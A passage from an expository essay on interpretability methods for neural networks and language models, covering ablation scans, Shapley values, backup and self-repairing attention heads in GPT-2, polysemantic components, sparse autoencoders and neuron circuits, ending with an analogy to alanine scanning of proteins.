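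Suppose, for illustration, that the network scores 10 with both the inhibitory loop (L) and the exciting connection (E), 10 with only L, 10 with neither, and 2 with only E. Ablating L from the intact network lowers the score by 8, while ablating E leaves it unchanged. A single-site scan would therefore miss E, even though L matters only because E is there. The Shapley value of L is (0 + 8)/2 = 4, and that of E is (−8 + 0)/2 = −4. The interaction is 10 − 10 − 2 + 10 = +8, the same as in the both-needed network. A positive interaction can thus mean that two components work together or that one counteracts the other's harmful effect.

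Fakhar and Hilgetag's measurements follow this pattern. They estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the components, which meant testing about 70,000 combinations of lesions. The self-connection had a high positive value and the connection from neuron −4 had a large negative one, although cutting the latter alone made no particular difference. The two also had the strongest positive interaction of any pair of connections. (For this they used a version of the interaction formula that averages over many states of the rest of the network, with 100 orders instead of 1,000 to save computation.)

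Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute this to its self-connection, but that explanation seems incomplete. Removing the whole neuron removes both the self-connection and the excitation it restrains, so the network can't get stuck on "do nothing". Since removing neuron 0 from the intact network barely lowers performance, its high value must come from networks in which other neurons are already missing. The ranking may be correct for those networks but not very informative about the intact one.

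Single-site lesions that lowered the score more also changed the correlations between the neurons' activities more, while Shapley values were not related to these changes. Fakhar and Hilgetag consider this agreement misleading as support for the single-site results, because both measurements come from removing one component at a time and so miss the same interactions.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Redundancy became a practical problem for research on language models when Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. Theirs is the handmade circuit that Li and Janson later compared with automated ones. It has 26 attention heads, and its main steps on the prompt about Mary and John are as follows:

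1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice and record the position of its first occurrence.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it into the prediction.

Wang and colleagues measured performance as the score for the right name minus the score for the other name, which averages 3.56 in the intact model. When they replaced the outputs of all three name movers with means, this difference fell by only 5 per cent, much less than one would expect given that these heads write the answer.

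Other heads had begun to write the name instead. Wang and colleagues gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight with the largest effect on the answer after the ablation. In the intact model, four of the eight closely resemble the name movers. The others behave differently, and one of them mostly copies the *wrong* name. Studying these heads only in the intact model would not have shown what they do after the name movers are ablated.

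Part of the recovery comes from two heads that, in the intact model, lower the score of a name they attend to, including the right one. When the name movers are ablated, these heads lower the right name's score less, so it partly recovers without any head taking over the name movers' function. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies the two heads in detail and attributes 39 per cent of the compensation to them. The backup heads raise the score through a different mechanism.

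The MLP blocks showed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the task well when they removed any one block except the first, but failed when they removed all the blocks after the first. Removing only one block at a time would have made eleven of the twelve blocks seem to hardly matter.

### Direct effects and self-repair

To measure compensation, researchers compare a component's direct and total effects. The direct effect is the component's own term in the sum that gives a token's final score. The total effect, which an ordinary scan measures, also includes the resulting changes in all later layers. If later layers did not change, the two effects would be equal. Ablation also deprives later layers of information, which could make the total effect larger.

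In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating an attention block often lowered the score of the model's leading token by less than the block's direct effect on that score, because later blocks compensated. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind language model on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named player plays. They replaced a whole attention block's output with its output on other prompts and measured each later block's direct effect on the token that the intact model ranked first. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

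Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They conjecture that training may sometimes damage components by accident and so favour networks that can cope.

Ablating a component can have a total effect of zero for two different reasons. Suppose a component adds 5 to the score of the right token. In one network, a later component cancels whatever the earlier one adds, so their sum is 0 with or without the ablation. In another network, a later component adds 5 only if the earlier one hasn't, so their sum is 5 either way. The earlier component therefore makes no net contribution to the score in the cancelling network, but it normally supplies the full 5 in the backup network. Comparing the later component's output before and after the ablation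 would distinguish the two cases, because it goes from −5 to 0 in the cancelling network and from 0 to 5 in the backup network.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether single heads show the same effect on ordinary text. They tested models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and defined

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

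If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens, the score rose after the ablation.

Some of this self-repair involved no other head or MLP block. Before the final scores are computed, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. A head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it tends to make the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number raises all the other contributions. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, then

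change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a token whose score is 15, and ablating the head reduces the divisor so that S/S′ = 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The drop is less than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling compensates for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, and they treat the figure as rough.

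Another part of the repair comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less when the head is ablated. A few neurons often account for much of the repair, but they differ from prompt to prompt. In one Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens where repair was greatest.

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism. After finding the rescaling effect, they concluded that some self-repair may be a side effect of ablation, which can put a model into states that no input would produce. Zero ablation changes the size of the stream most. For one head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where only the rescaling could compensate, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the right token even though the head had been raising that score itself. Rushing and Nanda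 recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

McGrath and colleagues warn that ranking components by total effect can misrepresent the intact network, and that more important components may also be more robust to ablation. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the search for circuits, because repair is usually partial and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they would stand out even if ablation understated their effects. This argument is reasonable for general text, but circuit research tends to use narrow tasks. In the task of identifying indirect objects, repair was almost complete when three central heads were ablated, so a ranking by ablation effect could miss them.

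### Correction between neighbouring layers

More recent work suggests that cancellation is routine in many models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually.

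Patrawala and colleagues tested whether each layer reacts to the one before it by multiplying a layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer received it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the larger the factor, the more strongly the next layer's output opposed the contribution. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as it, especially in early layers.

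They also estimated how the next layer responds to small changes in different directions. The next layer almost completely cancelled changes along many of the directions that mattered most in the earlier layer's contribution, and it amplified changes along others by about half. Suppose a layer adds 3 units in one of the cancelled directions and the next layer subtracts about 3. Ablating that part of the first layer's output also removes the subtraction, so all the layers after the second receive nearly the same stream as before. The measured effect is close to zero, although no other layer has taken over the first layer's function.

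This pattern is a plausible reason why ablating part of a layer might do little harm in newer models, but Patrawala and colleagues did not compare it with how much ablations reduce performance on particular tasks. They propose that one layer writes several candidate interpretations of a token and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but say they haven't tested this either. The pattern can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, because GPT-2 is one of the two model families that lack it.

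### Testing combinations

The simplest way to look for interactions is to ablate every pair. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs. Testing them on 1,000 prompts takes about 10.3 million passes through the network, roughly 70 times as many as a single-site scan. This is feasible for a small model. The model's 36,864 MLP neurons form about 680 million pairs, which would take about 680 billion passes to test in the same way.

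Even a complete scan of pairs would have missed much of the redundancy among the name movers, since removing all three reduced performance by only 5 per cent. There are 487,344 sets of three heads, and even more larger sets. Testing only pairs of heads that ranked high in a single-site scan does not help, because such a scan ranks redundant heads too low. A shortlist based on direct effects would be better here, though it would miss heads that work by passing information to later heads.

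Wang and colleagues used a more selective test. If a circuit is complete, removing a set of heads from it should do as much harm as removing the same set from the whole model. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the intact model's score difference, closer than the full circuit, which came within 0.46. But removing the name movers ruined the simpler circuit and barely affected the model, so the simpler circuit is incomplete. The full circuit passed the test for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But an automated search found sets whose removal left a gap between circuit and model of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score difference. The model could still do the task without those heads by using something the circuit didn't include.

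Shapley values take all combinations into account, but computing them exactly for 144 heads would require about 2 × 10^43 ablations. An experimenter can instead estimate them by sampling random orders of the heads. Each order gives one marginal contribution per head and takes about 144 ablations, so 1,000 orders take about 144,000 ablations, or 144 million passes if each ablation is run on 1,000 prompts. Using fewer prompts per order reduces the computation, as does removing heads one at a time and stopping once the network performs at chance. Fakhar and Hilgetag cite Ghorbani and Zou's *Neuron Shapley* (2020) as one method for estimating Shapley values in larger networks.

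Another approach, used by Shah and colleagues (2024), is to ablate many random sets of components and fit a linear model that predicts the score from which components are present. With 144 heads the model has 145 coefficients, so it needs at least 145 random ablations, and more in practice because interactions act as noise in the linear fit. If the experimenter ablates each unit with probability one half, the coefficients for A and B are 4 and 4 in both invented networks, the same as the Shapley values. The coefficients therefore don't distinguish the two networks, but the errors of the fit do. For the either-or network, the linear model predicts scores of 4, 8, 8 and 12 with neither unit, only A, only B and both, while the true scores are 2, 10, 10 and 10. A poor fit is a sign that components interact.

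One can add a term for every pair, which brings the number of coefficients to 10,441. Methods for sparse interactions assume that nearly all of these are zero and search for the few that aren't, which can take far fewer ablations than there are coefficients. Whether the assumption holds depends partly on how one writes the model. Suppose any one of three units is enough for a score of 10, and let a, b and c be 1 for a unit that is present and 0 otherwise. The score is then

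2 + 8(a + b + c) − 8(ab + ac + bc) + 8abc

which has seven terms besides the constant. If a′, b′ and c′ are instead 1 for a unit that is *absent*, the score is 10 − 8a′b′c′, with only one. That version is much sparser, but the one term shows up only in tests that remove all three units, and a method limited to pairs would not include it.

Some evidence from brain research suggests that methods based on combinations are more accurate. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) took the lesions of 581 stroke patients and invented brain functions that depended on one or two of 41 brain areas, so that they knew the right answer. Two methods that consider all areas jointly, one of them based on Shapley values, identified the responsible areas more accurately than two methods that consider each area separately. Part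 of this advantage wouldn't carry over to artificial networks, where researchers can choose exactly what to remove. A stroke often damages neighbouring areas together, so an area that does nothing can seem important because its neighbour is.

A case that Zavaglia and colleagues simulated also shows a weakness of Shapley values. Two areas inhibit each other, and the function is normal (1) if both are intact or both are damaged, and fails (0) if only one is damaged. Considering only these two areas, each has a Shapley value of (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, even though damaging either one alone abolishes the function. A single-site scan would detect this effect.

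### How much damage to average over

The main objection to Shapley values is that they mostly measure a component's contribution to heavily damaged networks. In a random order, a component is equally likely to come at any position, so on average half of the other components are missing when the experimenter restores it. The case in which only that component is missing has a weight of 1/n in a network of n components, or about 5 per cent for Fakhar and Hilgetag's 19 neurons and 0.7 per cent for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Michel and colleagues' translation model deteriorated sharply long before it had lost half of its heads, even though they removed the least important ones first. With a random half missing, such a model would probably produce little useful output, and a head's contribution to it may be unrelated to the head's role in the intact model.

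Yet redundancy only becomes visible in a damaged network. In the either-or network, A makes no difference until B is gone. An experimenter who fits a linear model can choose how much damage to include. If p is the probability of ablating each unit, the coefficient for A is 8p in the either-or network and 8(1 − p) in the both-needed network:

| Probability of ablation | Either-or network | Both-needed network |
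|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.8 |

When little of the network is damaged, the results are close to those of single ablations. A coefficient that rises with p suggests redundancy, and one that falls suggests that the component depends on others. Because this trend is more informative than any one row, it would make sense to repeat the fit for several values of p.

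Light damage, however, reveals redundancy only when a component has few backups. If any one of eleven heads could do a job, the coefficient for each would be 8p^10, since a head matters only when the other ten are missing. Even at p = 0.5 this is less than 0.01. The Shapley value would be 8/11, or about 0.7, but nearly all of it would come from networks that had lost many other heads.

Wang and colleagues avoided this dilemma when they found the backup heads. They removed only three heads, which they already believed did the same job, and looked for other heads whose direct effects had changed. This takes very few ablations and does little unrelated damage, but it requires a hypothesis about which heads do the same job. Fakhar and Hilgetag similarly recommend using single lesions less to map functions and more to test specific hypotheses, in combination with other methods.

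## Units that do different things in different contexts

A component's effect can also change from one input to the next while every other component stays intact. Suppose ablating a unit harms two tasks out of three. At least three explanations would fit:

- The unit performs one operation that both tasks use. For example, an attention head may copy whatever token an earlier head has located, whether that is a name or a colour.
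- The unit performs several operations, and the input determines which one. A head may copy names in some prompts and supply the next number in others.
- The unit helps to represent several features through superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

A unit is polysemantic if it responds or contributes to several unrelated things. The term covers a head that switches operations and a unit in superposition, but not a head that copies any token.

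*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, citing 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues, says that neural networks represent far more features than they have dimensions. This can work if few features are active at once. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three features, X, Y and Z. Each active feature adds a pair of numbers to the two activations:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
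|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Z | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To measure a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the feature's number for that neuron, adds the two results, and treats a negative total as 0. If only Y is active, the total for Y is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, while the totals for X and Z are both −0.5, which counts as 0. If Y and Z are active together, the activations are −1 and 0, and the totals for Y and Z are only 0.5 each. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are rarely active together.

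Setting neuron 2 to zero lowers the measurement of an active Y or Z from 1 to 0.25 and leaves X at 1. If each feature has one task that depends on it, neuron 2's effect profile for tasks X, Y and Z is 0, 0.75 and 0.75. A head could have this same profile whether it copies tokens for both Y and Z or switches between two operations. Swapping the head's output between matched prompts, as in the test with Anna and Maria, can help distinguish these two cases.

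### What an average leaves out

Most scans average a component's effect over many inputs, which can hide context dependence completely. The three invented units below contribute to the log probability of the right token, measured in nats. (Adding 1 nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.)

| Unit | Contribution | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | +1 on half of the inputs, −1 on the rest | 0 | 1 |
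| V | +5 on 1% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| W | +0.05 on every input | 0.05 | 0 |

The average effect of removing a unit is the right measure for choosing which units to delete to save memory, and by that measure U can be deleted. But the average is misleading for working out what the units do. Removing V makes the right token about 150 times less likely on one input in a hundred, while removing W makes it about 5 per cent less likely on every input.

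A small sample can also miss V's effect entirely. With 100 prompts, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) that V matters for none of them, and its measured effect is then exactly 0. With 1,000 prompts, V would matter for about ten on average.

Something like U occurs in practice. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) cites research on steering (adding a chosen vector to a model's activations) in which the same intervention had opposite effects on different examples.

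With zero or mean ablation, repeating the same prompt gives the same effect, so differences between prompts are not measurement noise. These differences may still mean very little, because adding a random vector to the residual stream would also improve predictions on some tokens and worsen them on others. The spread of effects therefore needs to be compared with the spread from random changes of the same size.

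### One operation in many tasks

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is close to a real example of unit V. It is one of the two heads that lower the score of a name they attend to, so it took part in the self-repair after researchers ablated the name movers. *Copy Suppression* measured the head's effect on ordinary web text and found that half of its reduction in the model's loss comes from 5 per cent of the predictions. The head's average benefit on those predictions is therefore 19 times that on the others.

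On most of them, the head seems to lower the score of a word that earlier layers predict will be repeated. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers sampled from the 5 per cent, 80 per cent of the cases fitted this description.

Earlier researchers had described such heads in terms of narrower tasks. They found heads that lower the score of the correct name in prompts about Mary and John, and heads that lower the score of the token that would continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. Head 10.7 ranks highest in GPT-2 small on both measures, and suppressing copies explains both behaviours, which had seemed specific to their tasks.

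The researchers estimated how much the description covers by removing everything from the head's output except what copy suppression predicts. This preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions, relative to mean ablation. The rest could reflect other operations or an imprecise description of copy suppression. The researchers also say they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses a copy or how strongly.

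Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for shared operations across a whole circuit. In GPT-2 medium, they compared indirect object identification with a task in which the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. They ranked heads by path patching, a form of activation patching that limits a swapped output's influence to chosen connections. Of the 32 heads in the most important 2 per cent for either task, 25 (78 per cent) were in both circuits. Mostly the same late heads copied the name in one task and the colour in the other.

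The percentage depends on the 2 per cent cut-off, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to quantify overlap. They also point out that not all circuits overlap, since a circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the one for indirect objects.

Some heads are used in only one of the two tasks. Head 19.1 is the most important head for the final answer in the name task, where it lowers the score of the repeated name. In the colour task, it attends mostly to the first token of the prompt and gives the colours less than 5 per cent of its attention. A researcher who scanned only the colour task would record it as unimportant.

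Merullo and colleagues then forced head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy from 49.6 to 78.1 per cent. When they instead did the same to three "inhibition" heads, accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent. In the name task, these heads steer later heads away from the repeated name. Making both changes raised accuracy to 93.7 per cent.

The gain alone is not very surprising, since the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. It does show that head 19.1 lowers the scores of colours as well as names once it attends to them. The change in later heads is better evidence for a shared circuit. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as one would expect from the name circuit. Head 19.1 seems to perform the same operation in both tasks, but its importance differs greatly between them.

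Tasks can also share heads because their answers take the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, which compares tasks with yes-or-no answers, notes that shared effects may come from how the model produces such answers and not from how it weighs the evidence. Merullo and colleagues' two tasks both end with copying one word from a short list, so the same caution applies to their late heads.

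More recent scans also find heads that matter for almost every task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found a few "universal heads", usually in the first or second layer, in all the Llama models and two of the Qwen models it tested. One of them, in Llama 3.1 8B, attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text. Without these heads, a model repeated one sentence over and over on mathematics problems, and on one set of programming problems it returned a function for testing prime numbers whatever the question. The researchers think these heads support coherent text in general. But general damage to the model could also cause such errors, so they aren't strong evidence that the heads perform the same operation across tasks.

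### Heads with several behaviours

*Successor Heads* (2023) studied heads that supply the next item in a sequence. One of them also completes acronyms, such as "AP" after "access points (", and helps to predict a number greater than an earlier one. It continued sequences most often, but its other behaviours were not negligible. The researchers called this the cleanest example at the time of a polysemantic component in a large language model.

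Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to estimate how common such heads are. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of each attention layer in GPT-2 small to get a list of features, each with its own direction. Each direction consists of 12 slices, one per head in the layer, and they measured how much a head contributes to a feature by the length of its slice as a share of the total. They then inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads. The ten features were closely related to one another for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90 per cent of the heads do at least two different things.

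Head 10.2 had autoencoder features for copying digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and for completing web addresses. A test without the autoencoder confirmed that the head matters for both tasks, which seem to have little in common. Ablating it increased the loss on each task more than ablating any of the other 11 heads in its layer.

The 90 per cent figure is less certain, since it rests on one person's judgement of which features are related. A head that copies any token could have ten top features about ten unrelated words, and the inspector would classify it correctly only by noticing that the operation is always the same. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed such patterns. The opposite error is also possible, because a head whose top ten features are related may also have unrelated features outside the top ten.

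Kissane and colleagues also found a difference between two seemingly redundant induction heads, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. Head 5.5 does this when a single token matches, while head 5.1 mostly needs at least two, so the heads would look interchangeable on a test set with only long matches. In real examples with longer matches, the researchers changed an earlier token so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

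Several later papers report the same mixture of shared and specialised components:

- *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) forced single heads to attend almost entirely to chosen words. Some heads improved translation with more than one choice of word, and others were involved in more than one language direction or grammatical phenomenon.
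- *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) used questions that require an intermediate fact before the final answer, and measured each component's effect on both. Many components contributed to both, though some groups mainly affected one.
- *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) looked at eight functions, such as visual perception and mathematical reasoning. Fewer than 7 per cent of the heads in a Qwen model scored above 0.9 in accuracy on any of them, and the scores for different functions were only weakly correlated.

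The low correlations in the vision-language model suggest more specialisation than Kissane and colleagues found. But the correlations come from scores based on the heads' activations, and these scores measure selectivity rather than importance.

### The same head under a different instruction

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) kept the facts in a prompt the same and changed only the task. Each prompt lists three numbered facts about which invented places are connected. One task is to say whether the connection in fact 1 is present, and another is to do the same for fact 2.

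For Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they also changed the task without changing the text. They calculated the average difference between a model's early activations under the two instructions, then added it to those activations while the written instruction still asked about fact 1. On all 512 prompts where the two instructions require opposite answers, each model switched to the answer for the other instruction. Random changes to the activations did not cause this switch.

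After the edit, heads in later layers responded to a different fact. Mohapatra and Bassett measured this by changing one fact at a time and recording how much a head's output changed. Fact 2's share of the total response rose by 97 percentage points in one head in Gemma and by 92 in a corresponding head in Qwen. The description "this head carries fact 1" would be correct only before the edit. However, "this head carries the fact that the task requires" would be correct both before and after, so the result doesn't show that the head is polysemantic.

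A head's influence on later heads also changed with the instruction. In the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, the same small push to one head lowered another head's response under one instruction (−0.0145 per unit) and raised it slightly under the other (+0.0010), so averaging the two effects would not accurately describe either.

Mohapatra and Bassett tested whether this matters for prediction. For each prompt, they estimated how a later head responds to changes in an earlier one, once with the edit and once without. They then used the estimates to predict the effect of a new change to the earlier head. In Gemma, the estimate made in the same condition as the new change had 53.6 per cent less error than the average of the two estimates, but in Qwen it had only 5.0 per cent less. They tested each estimate only on the prompt it came from, so such estimates may not carry over to new prompts.

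The changes in single heads also had little effect on the answer. Restoring one head's output to its value without the edit undid less than 2 per cent of the edit's effect. A component can therefore change what it carries almost completely and still have little effect on the answer.

*Shared relations, specific choices* reports that middle layers held largely the same signal whichever role the prompt asked about, and that later layers turned this signal into different answers. If a component writes such a signal, its output alone isn't enough to determine what the component does.

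### Keeping the effects separate

One way to avoid the problem with averaging is to record a component's effect on each input and look for groups of inputs with similar effects. For unit U, this would reveal two groups of equal size. With several components, each input has a list of effects, and a clustering algorithm can group inputs with similar lists.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt in an indirect object identification task and clustered the results. It found several families of circuits in each of three models, and prompts from the same template mostly fell into the same family. Templates differed, for example, in the order of the names ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). In Gemma, however, some clusters cut across all the labelled templates, so the researchers suspect that the model is sensitive to finer details.

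*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should look for one circuit per mechanism instead of one per task. If examples of the same task rely on different mechanisms, a circuit for the whole task merges them and may include only part of a mechanism that few examples use. The paper's method estimates a circuit for each example and groups examples with similar circuits, so its results depend on how the circuits are estimated, how similarity is measured and how many clusters are used. Someone then has to work out what the examples in each cluster have in common.

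Clustering can also produce meaningless groups. Suppose a unit's effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and are unrelated to the prompts' content. If an experimenter divides the prompts into those with positive and negative effects, the group averages are about +0.8 and −0.8, nearly as far apart as for unit U. To rule this out, the experimenter should describe the groups in terms of the prompts themselves, use the description to sort new prompts before ablating anything, and check whether the effects differ as predicted.

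Even when groups of prompts are really distinct, the model may process them by the same mechanism. Kissane and colleagues found that, in indirect object identification, the signal marking the repeated name's position mainly records whether that name first appeared before or after "and". Changing the names and adding filler text in two places preserved 93 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, as long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". Replacing "and" with "alongside" preserved only 43 per cent. Prompts with the names in opposite orders should therefore activate different features and could form separate clusters, although the model solves both in the same way.

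*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that most comparisons of circuits change the task or the structure of the prompt, and that researchers have paid less attention to variation in the inputs within one task. Without tests of that variation, it is hard to know how different two circuits must be to count as different mechanisms.

### Changing the unit

Clustering inputs doesn't help much if the experimenter is studying the wrong unit. In the invented layer with two neurons and three features, neuron 2 contributes to both Y and Z, and no choice of inputs makes it a unit for Y alone. An experimenter can instead remove Y's direction, which is the part of the two activations proportional to Y's pair of numbers.

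| What the experimenter removes | Drop in X | Drop in Y | Drop in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Y's direction | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

Removing the direction eliminates Y and does much less harm to Z. It isn't perfectly specific, because three directions in two dimensions can't all be perpendicular to one another.

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of them from the activations and writes each activation vector as

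activations = constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

where the d's are the directions and the f's say how active each feature is. Training keeps most of the f's at 0. In GPT-2 small, between 3 and 21 features were active on average in each of Kissane and colleagues' autoencoders. They inspected 30 features per layer and could interpret about 80 per cent of them. An experimenter can set one f to zero and so scan features just as one would scan heads.

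The error term is a problem because it contains whatever the features leave out. When Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's output with the features alone, they avoided between 76 and 99 per cent of the loss that zeroing the layer would have added. Zero ablation does a lot of damage, so this comparison favours the features.

The features may also be polysemantic or incomplete. One feature can become several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder, which researchers call splitting. In absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. Ablating the general feature would then not impair performance in those cases, so the scan would understate how much the network relies on the concept.

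Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, raise these objections and argue that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, with pairs of sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured the model's preference for "are" over "is". They ranked units by their estimated contribution, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced all the others with their means. They called a circuit faithful if it preserved most of the preference:

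faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (intact − nothing)

where "nothing" is the preference when every unit has its mean value. If the preference is 6 in the intact model, 0 with every unit ablated and 5.4 with only the circuit left, faithfulness is 0.9. They also required that ablating the circuit alone should remove nearly all of the preference.

With two changes, Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons comparable to circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used an MLP block's output, after the block's last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. (Huang's results for attention heads also depended on whether one intervenes before or after a matrix.) They then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, the method that Li and Subramani also used. With both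 changes, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results.

The number is small partly because the test replaces each ablated neuron's activation with its mean, which preserves anything that is the same in every sentence, including the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons therefore carry the difference between singular and plural, and many others may be needed to produce a verb at all.

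Arora and colleagues also traced neurons for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model, were especially meaningful. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, multiplying the activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggested. For instance, when they suppressed "Texas", the model named the capital of another state. On 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

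This is good evidence that some neurons have an identifiable role on these questions, but it is little evidence about the 234 neurons that the researchers set aside. They also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

A sparse circuit doesn't imply that each of its neurons does only one thing. In the invented layer, the circuit for Y has only two neurons, and both also serve other features. Arora and colleagues show that a few neurons can be enough for a given behaviour, but that doesn't settle whether those neurons do something unrelated elsewhere. Li and Subramani find that few neurons recur from prompt to prompt, which suggests that a list of neurons from one set of prompts may not apply to others. Still, neurons are part of the model and leave no error term, so it seems sensible to try them before training an autoencoder.

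### Naming the inputs

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the usual way of labelling heads, in which researchers choose some tasks, find the heads that matter for them, and name those heads after the tasks or the behaviour they observed. The paper argues that the resulting list of separate names hides how heads are related, and that polysemantic heads don't fit into it.

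A claim about a component's role is easier to defend if it is limited to the inputs used to test it. Biologists may have to limit their claims in the same way for proteins with several functions. Head 19.1 of GPT-2 medium lowers the score of the repeated name on prompts of the Mary and John type, but it normally does very little on the colour prompts. Forcing its attention supports a broader description that covers both cases, which is that the head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. This description also predicts what the head would do on other text, where further tests could show it to be wrong.

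Averaging a unit's effect over a wide range of inputs can hide what it does on rare ones, because common inputs dominate the average. The description of head 10.7 applies to web text, and it leaves out nearly a quarter of the head's effect. Suppose the head also helped to match brackets in code, and code made up 1 per cent of the text. Copy suppression could still account for most of the head's overall effect even if bracket matching accounted for most of its effect on code. To find out what the head does when the model writes programs, researchers would have to test it on programs.

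## How biologists read mutational scans

Biologists run the same kind of scan on proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a compact shape. The 20 common amino acids share the same backbone and differ in their side chains. Whether a protein can do its job, such as binding to another protein, depends largely on where its side chains sit in the folded shape. To find which positions matter, a biologist edits the gene so that cells make the protein with a different amino acid at one position, measures how well the altered protein works, and repeats this at the next position.

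### Cutting side chains back to alanine

Deleting an amino acid would shift the rest of the chain, so the biologist has to replace it with another. The usual choice is alanine, whose side chain is a single carbon atom with three hydrogens. Nearly every other side chain starts with the same carbon, so the swap removes everything beyond it. *Prediction of virus–host interactions and identification of hot spot residues* gives the standard reasons for using alanine: it eliminates the side chain's interactions, preserves the backbone's shape, and adds no bulk or charge. Glycine is even smaller, but according to *Overcoming phenotypic switching*, it would make the chain more flexible. A glycine scan would therefore mix the effects of losing a side chain with those of changing the backbone.

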